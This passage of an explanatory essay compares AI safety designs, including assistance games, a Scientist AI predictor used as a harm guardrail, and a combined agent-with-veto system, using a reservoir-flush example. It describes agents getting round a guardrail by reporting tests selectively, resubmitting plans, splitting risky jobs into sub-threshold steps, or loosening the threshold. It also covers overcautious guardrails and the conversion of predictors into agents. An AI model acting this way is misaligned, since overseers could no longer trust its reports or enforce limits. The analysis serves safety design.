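Each design can also fail by being too cautious. If a guardrail refuses harmless flushes, people soon notice because the plant loses output. If the machine in an assistance game wrongly leaves the valves shut, the operator will probably notice that too.

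Bayes' rule compares hypotheses with one another, so it can't show that all of them are bad. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* recommends a separate check, which is to simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether they resemble the real data. In one example from the paper, a study of American voters first assumed that income affected voting equally in every state, but graphs showed that this didn't fit the data. Using a more flexible model, the researchers then found a much larger gap in voting between rich and poor people in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

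The same check would work on the operator who opens each outlet half the time. After 20 mornings, the machine assigns a probability of 99.9% to θA. But if θA were true, there would be only about a 2% chance of her opening the slow outlet on ten or more of those mornings. The machine should therefore treat its model of her as suspect, even though θA is much better than its other hypothesis.

For the guardrail, such a check is useful only where there are data and people know what to look for. The winning theory in the example of two false theories closely fits nearly all the records, so a test of its overall fit would find nothing wrong. A test that looked at wells separately could flag a problem after a single contaminated well, which has a probability of one in a hundred under that theory. No check on the existing data will find a problem at a well that nobody has sampled.

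### Remedies and their limits

Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that better models of people usually lead to better inferences. Milli and colleagues found extra features safer than missing ones, but their robot was otherwise right about how the human chose. Grünwald and van Ommen found that extra variables made results worse when another part of the model was wrong. More flexible models of human error also let more objectives explain the same behaviour, which makes preferences harder to identify. Adding possible reasons for an operator's choices is therefore probably wise, but designers still need to check the expanded model against what people do.

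Designers could add an "unknown" hypothesis, which reserves some probability for none of the listed hypotheses being true. Suppose the plant's machine gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.05 and assumes that an operator of unknown type opens each outlet half the time. After the same 20 mornings, the probability of "unknown" is about 0.49 and that of θA is about 0.51, instead of 0.999. The machine again has a reason to ask, provided its designers have specified that a flush might be bad for an operator of unknown type.

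*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* warns that adding such a hypothesis can substantially alter the whole posterior, and someone has to decide how likely the data are under it. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) studies priors under which the posterior of a wrong model settles on the least wrong parameter value. If the prior gives even a little weight to larger errors in the model, the posterior no longer settles there. This partly helps safety, because the machine doesn't become falsely certain, but the machine may also keep asking questions indefinitely.

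If a guardrail includes an "unknown" theory that predicts tank tests as well as τ1 does, the tests will never shift probability from that theory to τ1. If the unknown theory also predicts harm from every action, a cautious guardrail that keeps it on the shortlist will refuse every action. If it predicts less harm, the designers have largely determined the guardrail's answer by choosing that prediction. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a similar problem with its "doom" model and relies on a human mentor to overcome it.

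Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η below 1, so that each observation counts for less. Their method, SafeBayes, sets η from the data. It did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and almost as well when the model was right. In one experiment, it set η to about 0.4. At that value, the plant's machine would give θA a probability of 95% after 20 mornings instead of 99.9%, and it would still defer to an operator who was wrong up to 0.5% of the time. But a fixed η of 0.4 only delays the mistake, because the probability would reach 99.9% after 50 mornings.

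A guardrail could multiply its estimates of harm by a safety factor. This helps if its model includes the relevant dangers but underestimates them. In the wells case, a factor of ten would raise the estimate from 0.0009 to 0.009, and the guardrail would still allow the flush.

**Imprecise probabilities.** A system can also keep a range of priors instead of a single one, and take an action only if it is acceptable across the whole range. Suppose the guardrail uses only τ1 and τ2, and the prior for τ2 can be anything from 0.05 to 0.5. After one tank test in which the fish survive, the chance of dead fish is between about 0.02 and 0.31, so the guardrail blocks the flush. After seven such tests, even the highest value is below 0.004, so it allows the flush.

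This protects against a badly chosen prior but not against a missing theory. If designers included τ3 and let its prior go up to 0.1, the guardrail would keep refusing until somebody tested a well. But if the prior can be anything from 0 to 1, no amount of ordinary evidence narrows the range, so the guardrail never allows anything.

**Trials with broad measurements.** A trial could reveal poisoned wells even if nobody had thought of τ3 beforehand. For example, the plant might release a small amount of the cleaning agent and then test the river, the soil and the nearby wells for anything unusual. The Predictor wouldn't order such a trial, and an assistance-game machine would assign it no value unless its model included something the trial could reveal. The operator, the town or a rule in the scaffold would have to require it.

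## Misuse by the people an AI serves or answers

An operator who cares only about output would go ahead with the flush even if a trial found poison in the town's wells, so a machine that has learned this about her has no reason to suggest a trial. In most of the earlier examples, a machine caused harm because it misjudged people or the world, but this one judges both correctly. It knows that the cleaning agent has a 10% chance of killing the fish and that its operator, θA, doesn't mind, so it opens the valves. If it were unsure of her objective, it might ask first, but she would say yes.

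The Predictor in Scientist AI doesn't act on anyone's behalf, so it won't flush the reservoir for her. But it gives the same answer whatever the reason for the question, so someone who wants to kill the fish can use an accurate estimate as easily as someone who wants to protect them.

### Machines loyal to one person

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a robot, Robbie, that considers only the preferences of its owner, Harriet. She has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general at almost the same time. Robbie solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Robbie would leave the plane alone if Harriet cared about the people this inconvenienced, but if she doesn't, nothing in its objective weighs against the delay.

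One remedy is to make owners liable for what their robots do, much as the law treats dog owners. Russell expects that Robbie would then delay planes in ways no one could detect. It could also do a lot of harm within the law, by pushing into queues or by walking past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they aren't ingenious enough to find them. Russell thinks that societies with loyal machines would be passing hundreds of new laws a day.

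A cruel owner is worse, because if Harriet enjoys other people's suffering, Robbie looks for ways to cause it and reports back so that she can enjoy the result. Learning more about the principal normally makes the machine in an assistance game more beneficial, but here a better estimate of Harriet's preferences, θ, makes Robbie more dangerous to everyone else.

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. Hanson therefore expects no more trouble from smart robot servants than from smart human ones. This is a fair answer to queue-jumping, which other robots can see and punish. It is less reassuring about the river, because the anglers' robots may learn of the flush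 only after the fish are dead. It also depends on the victims being able to afford robots as capable as the culprit's.

### Machines that weigh everyone's interests

The main alternative is a machine that adds up what an action is worth to everyone it affects. Suppose the plant's machine also counts an angler, who gains nothing from the plant's output and would lose 60 if the fish died. Flushing is worth 10 to the operator and −6 on average to the angler. The total is 4, so the machine flushes. With two such anglers the total is −2, so it does not. A machine that considered only the person harmed most would refuse even with one angler. Whether the machine flushes therefore depends on whom the designers decided to count and how they combined those people's preferences.

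Adding up everyone's preferences doesn't necessarily protect people from malice. Russell treats a person's utility as her own well-being plus a *caring factor* times someone else's well-being. Suppose the reservoir is already clean, so flushing gains the operator nothing, but she hates the angler, with a caring factor of −2. The flush lowers the angler's well-being by 6 on average, so it is worth (−2) × (−6) = 12 to the operator. Their combined utility changes by 12 − 6 = 6, so an impartial machine flushes.

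The economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving such preferences out of the sum, and Russell finds this reasonable. Without the operator's 12, the total is −6 and the machine refuses. The rule does nothing about θA, who is indifferent to the angler rather than hostile. In his earlier essay on provably beneficial AI, Russell had suggested a stricter test based on Kant's categorical imperative. It would reject any reward function that gives other people's well-being negligible or negative value, since nobody would get much reward if everyone had such a function. That test would reject θA too, but it would also let the machine overrule many ordinary selfish wishes.

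Either rule requires the machine to recognise what it is filtering out. Envy and pride are much more common than sadism and have roughly the same mathematical effect, because they too make a person gain from someone else's loss. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell listed all three as preferences to zero out. He is more cautious in his book, where he warns that envy is hard to separate from caring and that pride may be essential to self-esteem. A malicious operator can also hide her motive by saying she wants a cleaner reservoir, which makes her sound just like θA.

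Complete impartiality also has a commercial problem. If Harriet comes home hungry, Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Russell expects that nobody would buy such a robot, so he suggests giving it some extra loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to the price she paid. Hanson objects that giving Harriet any extra weight could lead Robbie to steal for her. The extra weight might not need to be large. In the plant example with two anglers, the machine goes back to flushing once it gives the operator's preferences more than 1.2 times the weight of each angler's.

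People may also disagree about the facts. Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the world. Suppose instead that the operator is sure the cleaning agent is harmless and the angler is sure it is deadly. Both will agree to test it and then do what the person who was right wants, because each expects to be right. Russell explains that in general the weight on each person has to shift over time towards those whose predictions come true. This gives more influence to people who understand the world well, whatever their aims.

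### Reasons to exaggerate

When a machine has one principal, she gains by teaching it what she really wants, but when several people share the machine, one of them can gain by misleading it. In the example with one angler, the machine flushes because the total is 4. If the angler convinces it that she would lose 110 instead of 60, the flush appears to be worth −11 to her, and the total falls to −1. The valves then stay shut, which leaves her better off by 6. The operator can respond by exaggerating how much the plant needs the output.

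*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) uses a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to show that this problem is very general. If people care much more about what the robot will do later than about what they do while it watches, any rule without randomness will sometimes give someone a reason to mislead the robot, unless the rule allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide. The town could hold an honest vote on whether to flush, since that question has two answers, but the vote would ignore how strongly people felt. Most of a machine's decisions also have more than two options.

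Working out which lie would help might still be too difficult in practice. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) tested this possibility for a common method of learning from demonstrations. Their algorithm quickly finds the misleading demonstration that would benefit a person most. Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people who talked to it. Pranksters got it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours, partly by sending it extreme messages and partly by sending a lot of them.

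Russell thinks people differ in how intensely they feel things, but typically not by very large factors, so a machine could start with a prior that enormous claims are unlikely to be true. This would help against someone who claimed to suffer a thousand times more than anyone else, but it wouldn't catch the angler, who claimed less than twice her real loss.

Fickinger and colleagues' own remedy is to have the machine learn from things people do for their own benefit, where pretending means giving up some of that benefit. The angler wouldn't pretend if convincing the machine took so many cold mornings at the river that she lost more than the 6 she stood to gain. In the paper's calculation for a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when a voter also benefits directly from the option she votes for, as much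 as from the group's choice.

This works best when the machine's later actions don't matter much more than the demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues note that the demonstrations matter less the more often the robot acts afterwards. If a machine watches a town for a week and then runs its water supply for years, people have a strong reason to misrepresent what they want during that week. Even a perfect method would only make people honest about their preferences, and it would not stop an operator from hating the angler.

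### Two ways to misuse a predictor

Building a predictor avoids the question of whose preferences to serve, but malicious users can still misuse it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described two ways someone could misuse Scientist AI. One is to ask it for dangerous knowledge, such as help with designing a weapon or propaganda. The other is to turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and including the results in the next question. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the user's software can keep a record. The paper says that users could also turn it into an agent inadvertently.

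Consequence invariance doesn't help against misuse, because it restricts how people train the Predictor but not how they use it afterwards. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse from their 2026 safety theorem, along with questions written to trick the system. The theorem is about dangerously wrong answers, whereas a malicious user wants correct ones. LawZero's statement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety therefore doesn't extend to misuse, since more accurate answers help this user more. In his essay, Russell also set aside surveillance, autonomous weapons and other misuse as a separate subject.

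The possibility of conversion also weakens the case for Scientist AI as a complete alternative to agents. The 2025 paper gives defence against a rogue system as one reason to build superintelligent AI before knowing whether and how it can be made safe. A rogue system could appear if hostile people turned a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. According to the paper, regulations and treaties can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

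### LawZero's limits and a dual-use question

Fornasiere and colleagues accept that someone will have to restrict and regulate access to Scientist AI. They are nevertheless optimistic about a public version, and think that two rules may be enough to make it safe:

- Users may ask questions only in the factual form, which contextualization keeps apart from records of what people said.
- Users may not ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in their position to make an illegal drug.

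A second copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions and any question whose answer it estimated was too likely to lead to harm.

The first rule should block a request for the words a skilled propagandist would use, because the request is about what a person would say. Both rules are less effective against *dual-use* questions, whose answers can serve good or bad purposes. Suppose a user asks how much of the cleaning chemical a river's fish can tolerate. A chemist at the plant needs the figure to set a safe dose, but a poisoner could use it to exceed that dose. Both rules allow the question because it is factual and mentions no agent.

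That leaves the harm estimate, which depends on who is likely to be asking. Suppose an honest user would kill the fish by accident 2% of the time without the answer and 0.5% of the time with it. A malicious user would succeed 20% of the time without it and 60% with it. The overall chance that the fish die is then:

| Share of users who are malicious | If the system refuses | If the system answers |
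|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 2.9% | 3.5% |

Answering makes the river safer if fewer than about 3.6% of the people asking are malicious. The second copy could therefore be right to answer the plant's registered chemists and to refuse the same question on a public website. Restricting access keeps some people out and also gives the system information about those it lets in. A malicious employee who is registered would still get an answer.

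A user could also ask several questions that each look harmless on their own. A check without memory would miss the pattern, so another part of the system would have to record what each user had asked.

The rule about agents is meant to prevent conversion, and it blocks the most direct request, asking what an agent would do next. It can't block every question that helps someone choose actions, because guardrails depend on such questions, including what would happen if the plant flushed. It would also block some valuable questions, such as whether depositors will start a bank run or whether people will follow a warning to boil their water. Some users will therefore need a version without the rule, which is the version an attacker would most want to reach.

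### What an attacker has to obtain

The designs put power in different hands, so an attacker has to obtain different things:

| | Loyal assistant | Assistant with several principals | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Its owner | Whoever chooses the principals and their weights | Whoever controls access and defines harm |
| What an attacker needs | To be the owner, or to pass for her | Influence over the list or the weights, or a convincing exaggeration | A way past the filters, and the means to act on the answers |
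| What the attacker gains | A capable planner that acts for them | A larger say in what a shared planner does | Accurate answers, or an agent if they build the rest |

Misusing a Predictor takes more work than misusing a loyal assistant. The assistant acts on whatever its user wants, whereas a Predictor's user must ask the right questions and then act on the answers or write software that does. This extra work should stop many careless or impulsive people, but it is much less of an obstacle to a well-funded group, because the software may be simple compared with the Predictor itself.

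Access may also be hard to control. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects most cyber threat groups to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. It adds that releasing capable open-source models probably makes it easier to build similar ones, for defence as well as attack.

If LawZero's Predictor were sold as a commercial service and an attacker could buy the plant chemist's account, the harm estimate would be unreliable, because the system would calculate it as if she were the user. Releasing the Predictor openly would be worse, because the filters are separate from the network and anyone running a copy could leave them out. An assistant that weighs everyone's interests has a similar weakness, because a person with full control of a copy could change the list of principals.

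Bengio and colleagues stress that technical measures alone can't deal with either kind of misuse, and call for legislation, regulation and international treaties as well. For a θA operator, the most useful law might be a legal limit on what may enter the river, backed by inspections, since it would apply whether she used a loyal assistant, a Predictor or neither. But if she had a loyal assistant and a fine would reduce the plant's output, the assistant would have a reason to hide the discharge, and the inspectors would need tools good enough to find it.

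## Combining deference with a limit on predicted harm

The town could also build its limit on what may enter the river into the machine that runs the plant. An agent unsure of the operator's objective would propose actions, and a separate Predictor would veto any that are too likely to cause harm. The agent would have a reason to ask questions and run tests, and the veto would not depend on what the operator wants. Both research programmes have described the parts, but the combination is still a thought experiment.

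### A payoff to maximise and a limit to respect

The agent looks for the plan a with the highest value of

Σ P(θ, τ | D) × U(a; θ, τ)

among the plans that satisfy

max P(harm | a, τ, D) ≤ c

The sum runs over every combination of objective and theory, as in an assistance game, while the maximum runs over the still-plausible theories, as in a cautious guardrail. A plan may begin with a question to the operator or with a test. At the plant, c is 0.05 and harm means that the fish die.

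The agent can't loosen the limit by becoming surer that its operator is θA, because θ appears only in the first line. A large payoff can't loosen it either. If designers instead subtracted 100 from the agent's payoff whenever the fish died, the agent would accept a 10% chance of killing them for any flush worth more than 10. Nayebi's ranked objectives also stop the task from outweighing safety, but within a single agent. In the combined system, the Predictor makes its own estimate of P(τ), so it may catch the agent's mistakes about chemistry.

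The harm estimate must also be able to stop the action, because an agent that expects to gain from a harmful flush could ignore a warning.

### One decision in order

Suppose that a test in a sealed tank would show for certain whether the cleaning agent kills fish, at no cost and with no risk to the river. The first decision then goes like this:

1. The agent proposes a plan. An immediate flush would fail the check, so it proposes the test.
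2. The Predictor estimates the harm, which is 0 for a sealed tank. Even if the tank had a 1% chance of leaking into the river, the cautious estimate would be only 0.01.
3. The guardrail passes the test, since the estimate is below 0.05.
4. The agent asks the operator, if her answer could matter or if the rules require her approval.
5. The agent runs the test.
6. The scaffold records the result as a direct measurement and the operator's answer as something she said.

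The agent then goes through the same steps for the flush. The scaffold can include the test result in the next question, so the Predictor doesn't need retraining to use it. If the fish in the tank died, the Predictor puts the chance of harm at 1 and the guardrail vetoes the flush before the operator sees it. This saves her from considering plans that can't go ahead.

The guardrail has to check experiments as well as flushes. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using it to screen experiments, because an informative experiment can be dangerous or unethical. At the plant, pouring the cleaning agent into the river would be the quickest way to learn its effects there, but it could also harm the river.

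LawZero describes a similar order for answering questions. In its example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor first estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

### What the test and the veto are worth

| System | Expected value to the operator | Chance that the fish die |
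|---|---|---|
| Guardrail alone | 0 | 0 |
| Deference alone | 6.0 | 0.06 |
| Test and deference | 9.6 | 0.06 |
| Test, deference and veto | 9.0 | 0 |

The guardrail alone blocks the flush because 0.10 is above its threshold. It never runs the test because it has no goal that the result would serve. With the test and deference, both types of operator approve a harmless flush, which contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9.0. If the cleaning agent is deadly, an operator of type θA still approves, which adds 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6.

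The veto removes that 0.6 along with the 6% chance of dead fish, so a θA operator who is overruled loses 0.6 on average across all cases. A θA operator whose test has gone badly loses the full 10.

The veto also gives the agent more reason to run the test. Without the veto, the test raises the expected value from 6.0 to 9.6. The veto blocks an untested flush, so with it the test raises the expected value from 0 to 9.0.

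Deference makes very little difference in this example. Once the result is known, either both types of operator want the flush or the guardrail blocks it whatever the operator says. Deference matters for what the definition of harm leaves out. Suppose the cleaning chemical breaks down harmlessly but turns the river green for a week. The guardrail would allow the flush, and only the operator could say whether she minded. The guardrail, in turn, protects the fish when the agent is wrong about the operator, for example if it has mistakenly concluded that she is θA and stopped asking.

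### An agent that looks for the guardrail's errors

If the test kills the fish, there is still a 0.6 probability that the operator is θA and would approve the flush, so getting the flush past the guardrail would be worth 6 to the agent. This result has a probability of 0.1, so a way around the veto is worth 0.6 on average. That equals the expected value the veto removes, and it gives an agent that faithfully serves its operator a reason to look for a way around the veto.

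The agent might report its tests selectively. Suppose the plant has only the weaker tank test from earlier, which the fish survive 40% of the time even if the cleaning agent is deadly. One survival lowers the probability of τ2 from 0.10 to about 0.047, just low enough for an averaging guardrail to allow the flush. With a deadly cleaning agent, the fish would survive at least one of three tests 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% of the time, so an agent that ran three tests and reported only a single survival could get the flush allowed that often. The scaffold should therefore record every test itself.

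The agent might also keep revising its plan until the guardrail accepts it. If a guardrail catches 99% of harmful plans, and its errors on different versions are independent, an agent that submits 100 versions of a harmful plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With three versions, the chance is about 3%. Limiting resubmissions therefore helps, though an agent that learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts.

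Bengio and colleagues expect problems when an agent has conflicting goals, such as a strong request from a user and a general safety rule. A highly capable agent might find a convoluted interpretation that lets it evade the rule. Its plan may also rest on conditions so improbable that the Predictor's estimates become numerically unstable. They suggest that the guardrail reject questions with very improbable premises, especially when harm could result.

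They also suggest using Scientist AI to evaluate an agent during training, which could catch problems early. But if training rewarded the agent for passing this evaluation, it would also favour plans whose dangers the evaluation misses.

Designers can reduce the agent's incentive to evade the veto by changing whose interests it counts. Suppose its payoff includes the angler who would lose 60 if the fish died. After a bad test, a flush under θA is worth 10 − 60 = −50, so the agent no longer gains by evading the veto. The guardrail would still protect people whom the designers had left out of the payoff.

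### Guardrails on current agents

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of this arrangement. The agents were language models working on digital office tasks or simulated household chores. In the first condition, the agent had no forecast of its actions' effects. In the second, it could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, a guardrail checked proposed actions and sent blocked ones back for revision.

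| Agent | Office safety score, no forecast | Optional forecast | Veto | Chores completed safely, no forecast | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The veto improved all four safety scores on the office tasks, while the optional forecast lowered two of them. The agents requested a forecast in fewer than half of the office tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one during the chores. When agents requested one during office work, they usually changed their action, but the new action was rarely safer.

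The veto helped only one of the four models on the chores. On the office tasks, it used about six times as many tokens as running without a forecast, and GLM-5.3-Flash's completion score fell by 8 points.

The forecasts were part of the problem. Most actions were safe, so a model could be right about most actions and still miss many of the risky ones. Several models missed far more risks when forecasting beyond the next action.

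A guardrail can score high on safety without being able to tell which actions are dangerous. When the researchers inverted the forecasts that Qwen's guardrail used, its safety score rose to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. In another version, the system first tried each action in an isolated copy of the environment. Safety violations still occurred later in the task, so testing each step separately is not enough to make a whole plan safe.

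These agents were not designed to be unsure of their users' objectives, and the forecasts came from ordinary language models rather than a model trained like the Predictor. The study is therefore better evidence about guardrails that companies could add today than about the combined design. It does support letting forecasts of harm block actions, at least for office work, because agents made poor use of forecasts they could ignore.

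### Shared blind spots

In the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same model to propose actions and predict their effects. When they had other models predict the effects of Qwen's proposed actions, the veto still improved safety and reduced the number of completed tasks.

A guardrail adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose each misses the danger in 10% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 1% of those plans. If the guardrail misses half of the dangers that the agent misses, both miss it in 5% of them.

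Shared training data makes this overlap likely. If nobody has sampled a well after a flush, neither system has direct evidence that the cleaning agent poisons wells. LawZero's short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. This could produce more overlap than training a Predictor from scratch, because many agents are built on similar models.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls". A well sample is a good example, because its errors don't depend on either system's training data. The operator may be another, if she knows things that aren't in that data.

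### Harms that stay under the threshold

The guardrail gives an agent a reason to divide a risky job into smaller steps. Suppose a full flush has a 12% risk of killing the fish, and each of three partial flushes has an independent 4% risk. The guardrail blocks the full flush but allows each partial one, although together they carry a risk of about 11.5%. A 5% risk budget for the whole job, along the lines Bengio and colleagues suggest, would stop the second partial flush.

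A budget for probabilities doesn't help if each harm is certain but small. Suppose every flush kills 2% of the remaining fish, and the designers define harm as a single flush that kills at least half of them. Each flush has a harm probability of zero, yet after 35 flushes more than half of the fish are gone. The definition has to cover the total loss over time as well as the loss from one action.

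### When the operator approves and the guardrail refuses

The simplest rule is that an action needs approval from both the operator and the guardrail. A θA operator then can't authorise a flush that would kill the fish, and any operator can refuse an action that would turn the river green. But two vetoes make inaction more likely, so a safe default matters even more if bacteria are growing in the reservoir. An order to shut the machine down should not need the guardrail's approval, because a mistaken Predictor could otherwise keep the machine running.

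If the guardrail instead refers difficult cases to the operator and accepts her decision, an operator with objective θA approves the deadly flush, and the chance of dead fish returns to 6%. Suppose a town official must also approve, and there is a 70% chance that the official cares about the fish, whatever the operator wants. The chance that the fish die is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.8%.

The same question applies to who may change the threshold. After a bad test, a θA operator could gain 10 by switching the guardrail off. Be Giant describes LawZero's goal as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI, instead of the few companies that build it. This makes sense for a guardrail that protects users from their own AI. But at the plant, the people deploying the system would gain from a looser limit.

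It would be better for the town or a regulator to control the threshold, perhaps with a public record of each change and a delay before it takes effect. The agent should have no control over it, since the agent would gain from a looser threshold too. Designers could count any attempt by the agent to change the threshold as harm, so that the guardrail would block it.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

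So far, the agent has asked for help when it judged, from its own probabilities, that an answer would be valuable. This fails if the agent is confidently wrong. Another rule is to ask whenever a situation is unlike those the agent has already asked about. Russell and his colleagues study this rule in two papers.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why an agent needs help. An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Trial and error can't guarantee a good result, because trying either action risks permanent failure. A mentor who knows which action is better can show the agent what to do.

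The earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), considers only how to avoid catastrophe. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor to show what she would do. Its score is the probability that it gets through every round safely. This is much stricter than an average over rounds, because an agent that takes a 0.1% risk 1,000 times has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

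The main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The loss from copying the action is at most a fixed number L times the distance between the two situations. Suppose that copying the mentor's dose from a day when the river was one degree warmer or colder adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk. An agent willing to accept half a point of added risk would ask whenever the temperature was more than half a degree from every temperature it had asked about. About 20 well-spaced questions would cover a range of 20 degrees.

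This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Then, as the number of rounds grows, the agent's rate of asking approaches zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

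The 2025 paper extends this to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world that never resets and may have infinitely many states. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place. Some earlier work measured only how well an agent did from wherever it had ended up, so an agent that had fallen into "Hell" could count as successful. The new agent's average shortfall against the mentor approaches zero, and the agent again asks for help less and less often.

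Learning can be extremely slow when many features of a situation matter. If T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall grows roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Under this bound, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

Unlike a Bayesian guardrail, this approach doesn't need a prior that includes the true theory, but it does need a measure of similarity that captures the relevant differences between situations. If the measure compares only temperature and flow, a day when both are normal may look familiar even if someone has just dug a new well beside the river.

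The guarantee also depends on the mentor. If she would flush a deadly cleaning chemical into the river, an agent that matches her performance can kill the fish too. The guardrail's veto would help in that case. The familiarity rule could also help the guardrail by sending unusual plans to a person even when the Predictor rates them as safe.

### LawZero's plans for agents

When Bengio introduced LawZero, he said he wanted to explore how Scientist AI could be a foundation for safe agents. In 2025, he and his colleagues wrote that a guardrail around a powerful agent might not guarantee safety, especially if the agent hid its goals. They expected stronger guarantees to require limits on the agent's own design. They suggested starting from a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails against harm and loopholes.

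This would avoid relying on an untrusted agent, but Bengio and colleagues warn that asking a predictor for plans with a high probability of success might resemble maximising a reward, and so bring back the problems of ordinary agents. If the same Predictor guided the agent and checked its actions, one error could also affect both the proposal and the veto.

Bengio et al. would first use Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, and whether any assurance of its safety could be more than probabilistic. They think an untrusted agent would be a poor assistant for this work because it might propose code with back doors that people couldn't detect.

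In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into scaffolding code that people can audit and the Predictor can block, though their safety theorem doesn't cover the resulting agents.

Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. If these include the planned guardrail, the demonstrations could show how well a veto works on agents that other companies have trained. Testing the veto in combination with deference would also require an agent that has a reason to ask its operator what she wants.
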